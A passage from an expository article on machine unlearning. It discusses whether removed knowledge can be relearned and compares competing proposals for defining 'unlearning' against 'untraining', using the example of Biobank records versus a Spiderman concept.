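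The test also needs independent facts. It would not work for Camila's family, because training the model on whom she married and who Wyatt's father is would let it infer who her child is. It would not work for an ability such as programming either, because practice on some problems helps with the rest.

Newer methods have not solved the problem. Deeb and Roger tested a model that its developers had trained to resist further training, and recovered as much accuracy as from the original model. In 2026, Atil and colleagues still described methods for removing dangerous knowledge as often shallow or reversible. The models trained on filtered biology data resisted relearning far longer, but they had never learned most of the material.

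Resistance to relearning is also a different goal from matching a retrained model. A model retrained without the bridge documents would learn the year quickly if someone taught it, and that would not be a failure. Relearning is evidence of leftover knowledge only when the unlearned model learns faster than a model that never had the knowledge, or recovers facts that nobody retaught it.

### Which task should be called unlearning?

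Because all these methods are called "unlearning", Yoon and colleagues propose reserving "machine unlearning" for removing the influence of a precisely specified forget set, with the retrained model or a stated substitute as the reference. They would name other methods after what those methods do, such as suppression, editing, refusal or obfuscation. Under this rule, removing the influence of 200 Biobank records would count as unlearning, but making an image generator forget Spiderman would not.

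Triantafillou and colleagues would almost reverse the terms, calling the Biobank request "untraining" and the Spiderman one "unlearning". They base this on the difference between training, which reduces errors on a fixed set of examples, and learning, which carries over to new ones.

If nobody can tell whether twenty pictures of Spiderman were in a model's training data, that is good evidence that a company has deleted the influence of those pictures, but the model may have learned about him from thousands of others. Triantafillou and colleagues cite a finding that gradient ascent and a related method can stop a model from producing a sentence while making paraphrases of it more likely. This is a clear failure if the aim was to remove the information, but not necessarily if it was to remove the influence of that one sentence.

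Triantafillou and colleagues think a concept has a retrained reference, at least when it makes sense to remove a well-defined full concept set. Yoon and colleagues disagree. They think requests to forget harmful behaviour or a famous person express a policy about what a model should say. They accept that such requests make the forget set hard to specify, but don't see that as the main problem. A developer who wants the model never to discuss Stephen King may not achieve that by retraining, even with a perfect list of documents about him.

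Yoon and colleagues answer several objections. One is that it is often enough for a model not to answer. They agree that this can be enough, but say that a developer who needs only this should claim nothing more. Another is that nobody can afford to retrain the largest models. They reply that the goal stays the same even when it is expensive to check, and that researchers can use a substitute if they explain what it represents. A third is that a retrained model may invent answers or repeat facts it learned elsewhere. They respond that deletion was never meant to prevent this, and a developer who wants to prevent it needs a different target.

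Triantafillou and colleagues consider the more familiar labels "data unlearning" and "concept unlearning" too vague. Any method may start from a list of examples, and its effect may range from nothing to the loss of a whole concept, so it isn't clear whether the labels describe a method's input or its effect. They also reject the suggestion that each paper define its own problem, because shared definitions would make results easier to compare. They say the proposal by Yoon and colleagues has a similar motivation but a different perspective, and they don't argue against it in detail.

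For a TOFU author, the choice of word matters little, because someone has already listed everything about that person and the two definitions lead to the same retrained model. For Spiderman, Yoon and colleagues have the better argument. Calling the goal a policy makes it obvious that someone must decide what the generator may draw, whereas a definition based on the full concept set can give the impression that the training data already determine this. The weakness of their proposal is practical, since many researchers already use "unlearning" for both tasks and are unlikely to stop.

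As a compromise, they would accept keeping the broad term with a qualifier, such as "data unlearning" or "behaviour unlearning", provided that each qualifier determines what counts as evidence. Researchers studying data unlearning would then have to compare their model with a retrained one or a stated substitute, while those studying behaviour unlearning would have to say which behaviour they want and test for it.
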